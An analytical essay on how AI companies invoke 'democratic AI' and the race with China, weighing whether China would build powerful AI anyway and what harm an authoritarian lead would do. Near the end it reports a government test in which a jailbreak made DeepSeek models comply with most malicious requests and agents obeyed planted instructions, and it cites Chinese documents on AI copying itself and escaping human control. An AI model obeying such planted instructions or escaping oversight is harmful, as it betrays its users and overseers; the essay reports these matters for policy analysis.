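The wording often reads like a sales plan. Lehane called the world outside China and its few allies the "Total Addressable Market". Although Tier I is supposed to be for countries with democratic AI principles, a country falls into Tier II because of its record on smuggling, not its treatment of its citizens. A repressive government might well qualify for Tier I if it had a good record on smuggling, faced no American arms embargo and was willing to sign the principles.

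OpenAI also used competition with China to argue for faster environmental permits, new transmission lines and quicker government purchasing. In an October 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) listed energy alongside chips, data and talent as a resource the American lead depends on. Power shortages can delay data centres, so this request is more closely connected to the lead than the one about copyright, but it is still a request for speed. The March proposals cover cyber, biological and nuclear dangers but never mention misalignment or loss of control, although OpenAI said in the same document that AGI was near.

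### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) began carrying out the export strategy with a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Governments that joined would get data centres on their own soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a start-up fund with local and OpenAI money. In exchange they would help pay for the infrastructure and invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI aimed to start with ten countries or regions.

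The first principle listed in a later paper on the programme's security was to "extend and maintain our technology leadership". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that foreign expansion was also important for making OpenAI's enormous investments pay off. The two aims are compatible, since revenue from abroad can pay for better models at home. But the programme contributes more directly to gaining users for American AI than to extending the US lead over China.

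OpenAI again defined democratic AI by free markets, users' freedom and limits on governments, and said these would "discourage the concentration of power". It didn't explain how it would stop a partner government from using AI to control its citizens. "Democratic" in this programme describes the technology and its American origins more than the governments that buy it. OpenAI didn't require partners to be democracies, and the first was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies.

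### OpenAI's statements of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI gave "democratic" a different meaning. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), says that representative governments, rather than companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI, and that no single lab should decide the pace of innovation. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of democracy, and it fills the gap in the 2025 definition.

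The proposal also lists loss of control among the most severe risks. It would require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The evaluators could recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it without penalty. Elected governments would therefore learn a great deal about frontier models, but the company would still make the final decision on each release.

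OpenAI asked Washington to strengthen export controls on chips and close loopholes. It called leadership in compute "a frontier safety strategy" as well as an economic and military priority, because the US needs the capacity to evaluate and govern frontier systems. That is a reason for the US to have plenty of chips, but whether it is also a reason to deny them to China depends on how the US uses its lead.

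OpenAI had meanwhile become more open to including China. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane said in May that OpenAI would support a US-led global body with China as a member. In the *Financial Times* in July, Altman proposed an international forum that, as described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. In September, OpenAI asked Washington to lead work on global technical standards, including for recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raises the question of whether Beijing would trust the US to define them.

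These proposals still assume American leadership. But a China that helps write common rules, or follows them, fits neither of the futures Altman described in 2024, so it is hard for OpenAI to keep claiming that only two are possible.

*Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) described the older contrast in July as still central to Altman's position. An OpenAI newsletter from that summer called democratic AI the way to protect American security and competitiveness, including against China.

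The contrast can also affect how a company sees its critics at home. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. One group had produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts, and acknowledged that the underlying debate was legitimate. Yet it also described American data centres as a foundation of the "democratic AI ecosystem". By that description, a town that votes against a data centre weakens democratic AI, even though the vote itself is democratic. People who use the phrase this way can easily mistake ordinary opposition for help to China.

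By autumn, China had a smaller place in some of OpenAI's main statements. Lehane (2026) didn't mention it in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, where he wrote that shared standards should cover when AI development ought to slow or stop. OpenAI took part in wider commitments on the subject that month. In October Altman told POLITICO that AI could go wrong in two ways, through loss of control or through an excessive concentration of power in the name of safety. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that he considered it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and distribute its benefits. One of the two dangers was now apparently something that Anthropic might bring about, whereas in 2024 the future to avoid had been authoritarian rule by states such as China and Russia.

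Altman still wanted America to lead, and said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best. But he objected to an approach to chip controls that would benefit only Americans. He argued that model weights can be sent over a network, so blocking hardware can't solve the long-term problem. This can be reconciled with the June proposal, because controls could help for a time without being a permanent answer, but it suggests that Altman expects less from them than Amodei does.

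### Google and Meta

On 4 February 2025, Google published *Responsible AI*, a post about its updated AI principles. It says that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that supports national security. The update also dropped Google's pledge not to use AI for weapons, as Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. Google therefore used the premise mainly to justify working with democratic governments on defence, which doesn't require building the next model sooner.

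Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google had a duty to help where it was especially able to, such as in defending against cyber and biological attacks. He also argued that the old restriction mattered less because so many models were now available. He remained opposed to lethal autonomous weapons.

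In the same post, Google announced new safety rules for the risk of an AI system "deliberately undermining human control". It did not connect this risk to its claim, a few paragraphs away, that democracies should lead. Hassabis came closer to connecting them when he told Axios (2025) that rules for advanced AI had to be international because nations would otherwise compete. That is a reason to worry about the "global competition" that Google takes as given in its post. Google (2026) said in its responsibility report that the updated principles still guided its work.

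Meta's argument is about whose models the world uses. In a March 2025 submission quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It argued that export controls on open models would let DeepSeek and other Chinese companies set the global standard and embed authoritarian values in it.

Meta is right that developers who can't get an American open-weight model may use a Chinese one. But publishing a model also makes its capabilities available to China, because Chinese developers can download it. Platformer noted that researchers had already used Meta's Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta's strategy might therefore give the US a lead in users while shrinking its lead in capability. The claim about embedded values is also weaker for open models than for closed ones, since anyone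 who dislikes an open model's values can retrain it.

The argument got wider support in July 2026, when Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter didn't directly mention China, although it came four days after reports that the administration might ban Chinese models. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which both do, joined within days, but Anthropic had not.

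According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg gave a broader reason that month, arguing that widely available "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. This argument opposes concentrated power anywhere, including in the United States, so it gives Americans no special claim to lead.

### How the versions differ

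| | What "democratic" means | Main danger | Chips and exports | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Rule by democracies, later with limits on how coalition members use AI | Military domination and repression | Deny chips to China, export American AI to others | Discussed, but absent from the steps of the 2024 entente |
| **OpenAI, 2024–25** | Free markets, users' freedom, limits on governments | Repression, cyberattacks and Chinese control of markets | Deny chips to China, sell widely elsewhere | Absent from the Action Plan proposals |
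| **OpenAI, 2026** | Elected governments set the rules for frontier AI | Catastrophe, concentrated power and loss of American leadership | Tighter controls in June, doubts from Altman in October | Named as a severe risk |
| **Google** | Freedom, equality and human rights | Threats to democratic values and security | No position in the 2025 post | In the same post, but unconnected |
| **Meta** | Broad access to American open models | Chinese models becoming the standard | No export controls on open models | No part in its case against export controls |

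The remedy a company favors depends largely on the danger it has in mind. If the danger is war, a lead in the strongest models matters most, and giving those models away would be reckless. If the danger is that the world will come to depend on Chinese technology, cheap and slightly weaker American models may do more good than a better one that few people can use. Neither remedy does much to reduce repression inside China.

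The companies' proposed remedies also serve their own interests. Meta had published its models and opposed limits on publishing them, while OpenAI wanted help selling data centres and ChatGPT abroad. The companies may be sincere, but their agreement on democratic leadership is weak evidence for any particular policy because they disagree about what leadership requires.

### One premise for and against regulation

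OpenAI has cited the need to stay ahead of China on both sides of the debate about regulation. In August 2025, after the March proposals, it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to ask for rules in line with national standards. Announcing the letter, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race with California's industries "tangled in state-by-state regulations". Others also wanted relief from state laws. Just Security found that federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, was a common theme in the Action Plan submissions it compared.

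By June 2026 OpenAI (2026) was supporting safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In September Lehane endorsed four more California bills and called for mandatory national rules, which he described as "essential to American leadership". He argued that a technical lead would matter little if people didn't trust AI enough to adopt it.

The advantage attributed to China also changed. In 2025 it was that American state laws would be hard to enforce against Chinese companies. *Keeping America out in front on AI*, OpenAI's summer 2026 newsletter, said instead that China had a national strategy and national standards while America had a patchwork.

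In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI wanted one federal system to replace differing state rules on frontier safety. In return, companies would have cooperated voluntarily under its 2025 proposal, while its 2026 proposal would require them to undergo evaluations and annual audits and to report incidents.

The premise can support both positions because it doesn't cover the effects of safety rules. Someone who thinks these rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones will conclude that the US should avoid them, while someone who thinks they prevent accidents and build trust will conclude that the US needs them. Whether a particular rule helps or hurts the US depends on which effect is larger, and OpenAI gave no measurement of either in 2025 or 2026.

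Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of "the recent jump in capabilities". That explanation has little to do with China, since it would be an equally good reason to regulate dangerous technology if China had no AI companies.

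## The premise that China would build it anyway

OpenAI's arguments for and against safety rules both assume that China will keep building AI regardless of what the United States does. Amodei stated this premise most strongly in January 2026, when he wrote that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if the democracies stopped. He thinks powerful AI emerges almost by itself from enough data and computation, and that its creation was probably inevitable once humanity had the transistor. He doesn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt.

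The transistor may have made powerful AI inevitable in the long run without determining whether it arrives in 2028 or 2048, or who builds it. The leadership argument depends on a more specific claim, that a rival is close enough behind to make slowing down dangerous. Talk of inevitability can also discourage people from trying to change anything. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticises such talk for giving governments an excuse to do nothing, as though the race had a momentum of its own.

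The premise combines three claims about China:

- Its government is trying to build powerful AI before anyone else.
- Its companies are trying to build powerful AI, whatever the government wants.
- Neither would slow down if the United States did.

The premise could be true even without the claim about the government, because ambitious Chinese companies might be enough to build frontier AI. It would be false if China would slow down when the United States did.

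### What the Chinese government wants

The best-known evidence of Beijing's ambition is a 2017 State Council plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan came five years before ChatGPT and covered the whole AI industry, so it shows that China wants to lead, but not that it wants to build the kind of system Amodei describes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites two later signs that China takes AI very seriously. The state-owned Bank of China announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion), and the authorities told Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

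China's recent official plans mostly treat AI as a tool for the rest of the economy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the "AI+" initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative is mainly meant to spread AI across many industries, to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but commits the government only to "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

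A government that sees AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, has less reason to race to AGI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that such technologies change the balance of power by spreading through an economy over decades, and that the country that spreads them best gains more than the country that invents them. On this view, reaching AGI a year early matters much less than training enough engineers to use it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi Jinping sees AI as a technology that enables a huge number of industries. But Sheehan also said that Chinese leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology.

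A published strategy that doesn't mention AGI is weak evidence that China isn't racing to build it, because a government racing in secret would hardly say so. Transformer gives stronger evidence, which is that Beijing hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power. A state short of chips would probably have to do that to race, and it would be hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the US has imposed anything like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, although the travel advice is a small step in that direction.

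The evidence so far suggests that the Chinese government is not racing to build AGI, but it doesn't rule out a race in 2027. Beijing's priorities could change quickly, and even a policy of wide AI adoption supports the laboratories that build the models.

### What Chinese companies want

The evidence about companies has moved the other way. Thompson reports that many experts who used to insist Chinese labs weren't seriously pursuing AGI are now less certain. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building it. Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, also names AGI as its goal. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese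 companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, which may be why they worry less about losing control.

Chinese AI startups such as Zhipu have much less money than their American rivals. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised, including in its stock-market listing, with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Many Chinese scientists also expect a different route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. This route would probably be slower than having software improve itself, and it suits a country with many robot factories and few advanced chips.

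A small budget is better evidence of what a company can afford than of what it wants, though. If Chinese labs could buy as many chips as they liked, some of them would probably spend much more. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier on this question, told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI and recursive self-improvement more than most people think. He also said that they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American labs' work on alignment and security.

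Chorzempa's description supports the claim that Chinese companies want powerful AI, but raises doubt about how well they would do on their own. A follower doesn't have to discover which methods work and may be able to distil the leader's models. If the leader stopped, the follower could keep going, but more slowly.

### Whether China would slow down too

Nobody has seen how China would respond to an American slowdown, because American companies haven't slowed down. Amodei's forecast relies mostly on how great powers usually behave. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he said the two countries were in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with nobody above them to enforce a deal, and he expected them to race by default. He had also heard that American delegations found little Chinese interest in discussing AI safety. But he allowed that really convincing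 evidence of danger to every country might change things, and said people who wanted a pause should work on producing that evidence first.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a first official dialogue between the United States and China in Geneva in May 2024, and an agreement later that year that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue lapsed when the American administration changed. The Asia Society blames this mainly on the talks having been run by generalists who lacked technical expertise or authority over frontier models.

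Chinese regulators were already writing about loss of control in 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through a series of official documents and statements:

- **September 2024:** An AI safety framework, issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator, says that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.
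- **September 2025:** An expanded version adds the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and makes preventing loss of control a principle of governance.
- **May 2026:** New guidelines tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.
- **July 2026:** Xi says that AI should "always remain under human control".
- **August 2026:** A senior foreign ministry official tells a United Nations meeting that China is speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

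Prominent Chinese researchers also have their own AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence a pivotal moment for how China governs frontier AI, but expect it to face substantial challenges at home.

The most striking statement came in an essay published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is good evidence that Party members can now discuss the danger openly, but much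 weaker evidence about what China would do, because it doesn't call for slowing down and some readers take it as the journal's own view.

Other Chinese responses support Amodei. When American researchers warned in September that AI could cause human extinction, Beijing dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering". That week, China's minister of state security published an essay on AI's dangers that ranked social stability and cyberattacks first and never mentioned extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, who wonders whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that worry Americans and suggests that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". A developer who thinks this way will treat American warnings as a reason to catch up.

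China would therefore probably not stop merely because the United States had, but it might still agree to a joint slowdown. A government that expects its rival to cheat, or to restart first, will reject a one-sided pause even if it would accept a joint one it could verify. Sheehan, who thinks the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, doubts that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. If Chinese leaders share this doubt, they would give up less in a joint slowdown than Amodei assumes.

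"Keep going" also doesn't specify how fast. In his January essay, Amodei estimates that China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and his case for export controls relies on that weakness. So even he doesn't think China would build powerful AI just as soon whatever Americans do. His version of the premise lets the democracies slow down, but only to a limited extent.

If Chinese labs rely on American safety research, a complete American halt might make their work less safe as well as slower. That would be a reason to continue the safety research and let Chinese labs use it, but not obviously a reason to keep building stronger models.

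### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think that Americans are helping to make the premise true. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that both an AI race and the story of one are dangerous. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up their point, arguing that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The fiction is dangerous because it may be self-fulfilling. If Beijing concludes that Washington is seeking permanent dominance through AI, it has a strong reason to seek it first.

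American claims about China's AGI efforts have sometimes gone well beyond the evidence. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Seven years later, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report. That recommendation gave Chinese officials better grounds to suspect an American project than Altman seems to have had for his claim about China.

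Talk of a race also weakens those on each side who want to be careful. In the United States, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Lawfare. In Shanghai, a participant in a 2025 meeting complained that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the resulting attitude a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which states give up rules to outrun their adversaries.

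It is harder to establish how far the talk has changed Chinese plans. American chip restrictions began in October 2022 and probably affected Chinese companies more than any essay did. Several of the critical sources also aren't independent of each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article with its author, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. Since he published *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Chinese labs have become more open about wanting AGI. He may have underestimated them, or the prophecy may be coming true, and we can't tell which from the timing alone.

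The leadership argument itself appears to cause resentment. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, interprets Amodei's coalition of democracies largely as an attempt to please Washington and protect Anthropic's market position. According to Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), many Chinese observers have trouble believing that American developers are sincere. Chinese engineers once saw their American counterparts as fellow technologists, but in her account some now conclude that the Americans are really driven by hostility to China.

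Defenders of the premise can reply that companies compete whatever governments say. The historian Niall Ferguson, in a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and another between the superpowers. Companies would still want customers, investors and talented researchers even if no politician mentioned China. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whom Zhang quotes, expects AI to take over his work within about a year, but he keeps going because other companies' models would improve and end his career anyway.

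I find this reply convincing as an explanation of why somebody will build powerful AI, but it doesn't help the leadership argument much. If American companies are mainly racing each other, China isn't the main reason they are going so fast, and a single American law could slow all of them. Amodei himself said in the ChinaTalk interview that the same law can cover all the other Western companies.

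### The German bomb and the missile gap

Liu also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent. But the atomic bomb is a useful case for examining the premise, because many scientists gave fear of a German bomb as their reason for building such a terrible weapon.

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The American effort grew into the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. But by mid-1942 German officials had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept only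 a small research programme. Allied investigators learned this in November 1944 from papers they captured in Strasbourg. The United States continued its project and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable but wrong, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because of that threat, left Los Alamos in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb effort, but hardly anyone else did. The project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and they tested a close copy in August 1949.

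The parallel with Germany's wartime atomic bomb effort fails in an important way, because the Allies had to guess at a secret programme in an enemy country, while anyone can download and test China's open-weight models. Those models show that Chinese labs, unlike Germany's physicists, are capable and not very far behind. Outsiders still have to guess what China intends and how it would respond if the United States slowed down.

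The "missile gap" was a mistaken belief about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. After it launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it was also ahead in intercontinental missiles. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had been ahead all along, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

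Some of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain from a bigger arsenal, and Rendall and colleagues liken this to the technology industry's lobbying today. The American build-up may also have encouraged a Soviet one. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up the Americans caused.

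But an exaggerated threat can still be real. The Soviet Union did want missiles, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by boasting about them. The overestimate was also fairly easy to correct once satellites could photograph launch sites, but satellites can't detect a better method for training AI. And a few hundred extra missiles made little difference once each side could destroy the other, while a small lead in AI might grow if AI speeds up its own development.

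### When "someone else would do it" is a justification

Even if the premise is true and somebody will build powerful AI whatever a particular company does, it isn't obvious that the company is morally permitted to build it. Most people wouldn't excuse a hired killer on the grounds that the client would otherwise have hired someone else.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can have a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will do the research faster. If only consequences matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this answer left out George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

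Anthropic's case for being at the frontier resembles the case for George's taking the job, but George keeps the keener chemist out because the laboratory has only one vacancy. The AI industry has no fixed number of places, and OpenAI and Google didn't leave when Anthropic entered. They gained another competitor.

Even if only consequences matter, the answer depends on how much the company speeds up everyone else. Suppose that its work brings powerful AI forward by *d* months, and that each month of extra preparation would have reduced the chance of catastrophe by *r* percentage points. Suppose also that the company reduces that chance by *b* points in other ways, such as by doing safety research or helping democracies to lead. Leaving aside the benefits of having AI sooner, building is justified only if

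*b* > *r* × *d*.

"Someone else would do it" means that *d* is close to zero. If so, a small benefit is enough, though the company still has to show that there is one. If *d* is six months and *r* is half a point, the company has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than three points to make up for the lost time. Nobody knows the true values, but the formula shows why it isn't enough to establish that AI is inevitable, since it could still come too soon.

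For a leading developer, *d* is probably well above zero. DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after OpenAI first showed a reasoning model to the public. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), finds that open models consistently approach the frontier within months, as others learn to reproduce its capabilities more cheaply. If Anthropic is right that Chinese labs distil its models, its own work helps them follow so closely. The excuse works best for companies far behind the frontier, because they give others much less to copy, but these are also the developers that matter least.

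The excuse also can't apply to all the developers at once. Amodei points to other companies and to China, and Liu, at DeepSeek, also points to other companies. Each may be right that the others would build frontier AI anyway, but together they are the ones building it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether going fast is good even from a selfish point of view. If the AI is likely to harm whoever builds it first, a rival's determination to do so is a reason to warn or restrain the rival, not to build it first.

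A developer who builds frontier AI only because others would has a strong reason to want a limit that binds every developer, since it would remove both the danger and the excuse for building. American law could impose such a limit on American companies, but including China would require an agreement that both countries could verify.

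## The harm expected from an authoritarian lead

Even if China will build powerful AI whatever anyone else does, democracies need to build it first only if a Chinese lead would be much worse than a democratic one. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it would be, because a government could use powerful AI to control its own people and to conquer other countries. The evidence for the first mechanism is much better.

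### Repression without enforcers

A dictator can't personally watch or shoot very many people. He needs police, soldiers and informers, and there are limits to how inhumane most of them are willing to be. Amodei thinks AI removes these limits, because machines can watch people and eventually shoot them.

Troops' refusal to follow orders has sometimes mattered a great deal, but it is an unreliable limit on those in power. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow collapsed. But in May 1989, when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, he went to prison and other officers led the army into the city.

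Anthropic points to Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live, as the best-documented case of AI-assisted repression. It says security agencies there have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress people on a scale "that humans alone could not achieve". Published investigations support most of this. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that connects Xinjiang's police to a central data system. The system flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours, and the app sent officers to investigate them. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the system picked out 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested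 another 706.

Xinjiang is weaker evidence that AI replaces enforcers. The regional government advertised close to 100,000 security jobs in about a year while building its surveillance system, and it sent more than a million officials to stay in people's homes. Computers produced the lists of suspects, but people interrogated and guarded them. Today's models could take over much of the clerical work, such as reading messages and flagging those that look disloyal. Replacing the guards would take robots or armed drones, which no government has yet used in this way, so it remains a forecast.

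The Xinjiang system also worked with 2017 technology. A government can repress its people with AI well behind the frontier, so keeping China six or even eighteen months behind would do little to protect Uyghurs. Amodei answers that a coalition with much better AI could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, but he doesn't explain how it would limit abuses inside a country with nuclear weapons.

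### Conquest and runaway advantage

For the second mechanism, Amodei imagines that one country's military owns the whole "country of geniuses" and that no other country has anything like it. He compares the resulting war to one between humans and mice. He reasons that a repressive government that won could impose its system on everyone, creating "a global totalitarian dictatorship".

According to Anthropic, China's military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks.

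But other countries would have AI too, and if theirs were only slightly worse, they would hardly be helpless. The mechanism therefore also requires the lead to grow. Amodei worries that recursive self-improvement might let the leader pull further ahead until nobody could catch up. Without that growth, a Chinese lead of a few months would be a serious military problem but would probably not end other countries' independence.

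Amodei lists four tools that worry him most:

- Fully autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones, with a powerful AI coordinating them, might defeat any army in the world. At home they could follow every citizen around.
- Surveillance. Powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the communications it found there. It could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so explicitly.
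- Propaganda. An AI agent that had known someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions. He thinks such agents could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most.
- Strategic advice. A "virtual Bismarck" could plan a government's diplomacy and wars, improve its use of the other tools and invent new ones.

Of the expected harms, surveillance has the most evidence and propaganda the least. Amodei's evidence on propaganda is that some people already develop delusions while talking to chatbots or fall in love with them. These effects are real, but they happen to a minority of users who chose to keep talking. Brainwashing most of a population, including people who distrust the government that supplies the chatbot, would be much harder.

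He believes that all four tools tend to favour autocracies, although he accepts that some have legitimate uses in defence. The advantage to autocracies is easy to see for surveillance, which a democracy isn't supposed to use on its own citizens. It's less obvious for strategic advice, which might help a badly informed democracy at least as much as a badly informed dictator.

### Whom Amodei worries about

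Amodei says he worries about whoever has the most access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression. He ranks four groups, in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second in AI and the country most likely to overtake the United States. It is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, so it has the clearest path to the outcome he fears.
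2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. Their laws normally stop them from turning their armies and spies on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards.
3. Undemocratic countries with large data centres. Most can't build frontier models, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and use the AI running there.
4. AI companies. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

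The United States would top the list of threats if the ranking considered only access to AI and existing power. China comes first because of its history of repression and its chance of catching up. This is a reasonable way to rank threats to the people living under each government, but a ranking of threats to other countries should also consider an important factor it leaves out, how each government behaves abroad.

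### Are Chinese models less safe?

Anthropic also argues that a Chinese lead is dangerous because Chinese labs take fewer precautions. It cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST summarized the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025. The testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. They made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt intended to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of the requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

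TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran model weights locally instead of using the vendors' online services. The DeepSeek results therefore apply to people who download the models, and DeepSeek's website may have had extra filters. CAISI also has a stake in the result, since part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI.

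But Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, as saying that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, tested models from 15 developers around the world in 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on safeguards. Google was among the 15, so at least one leading American company also fell short.

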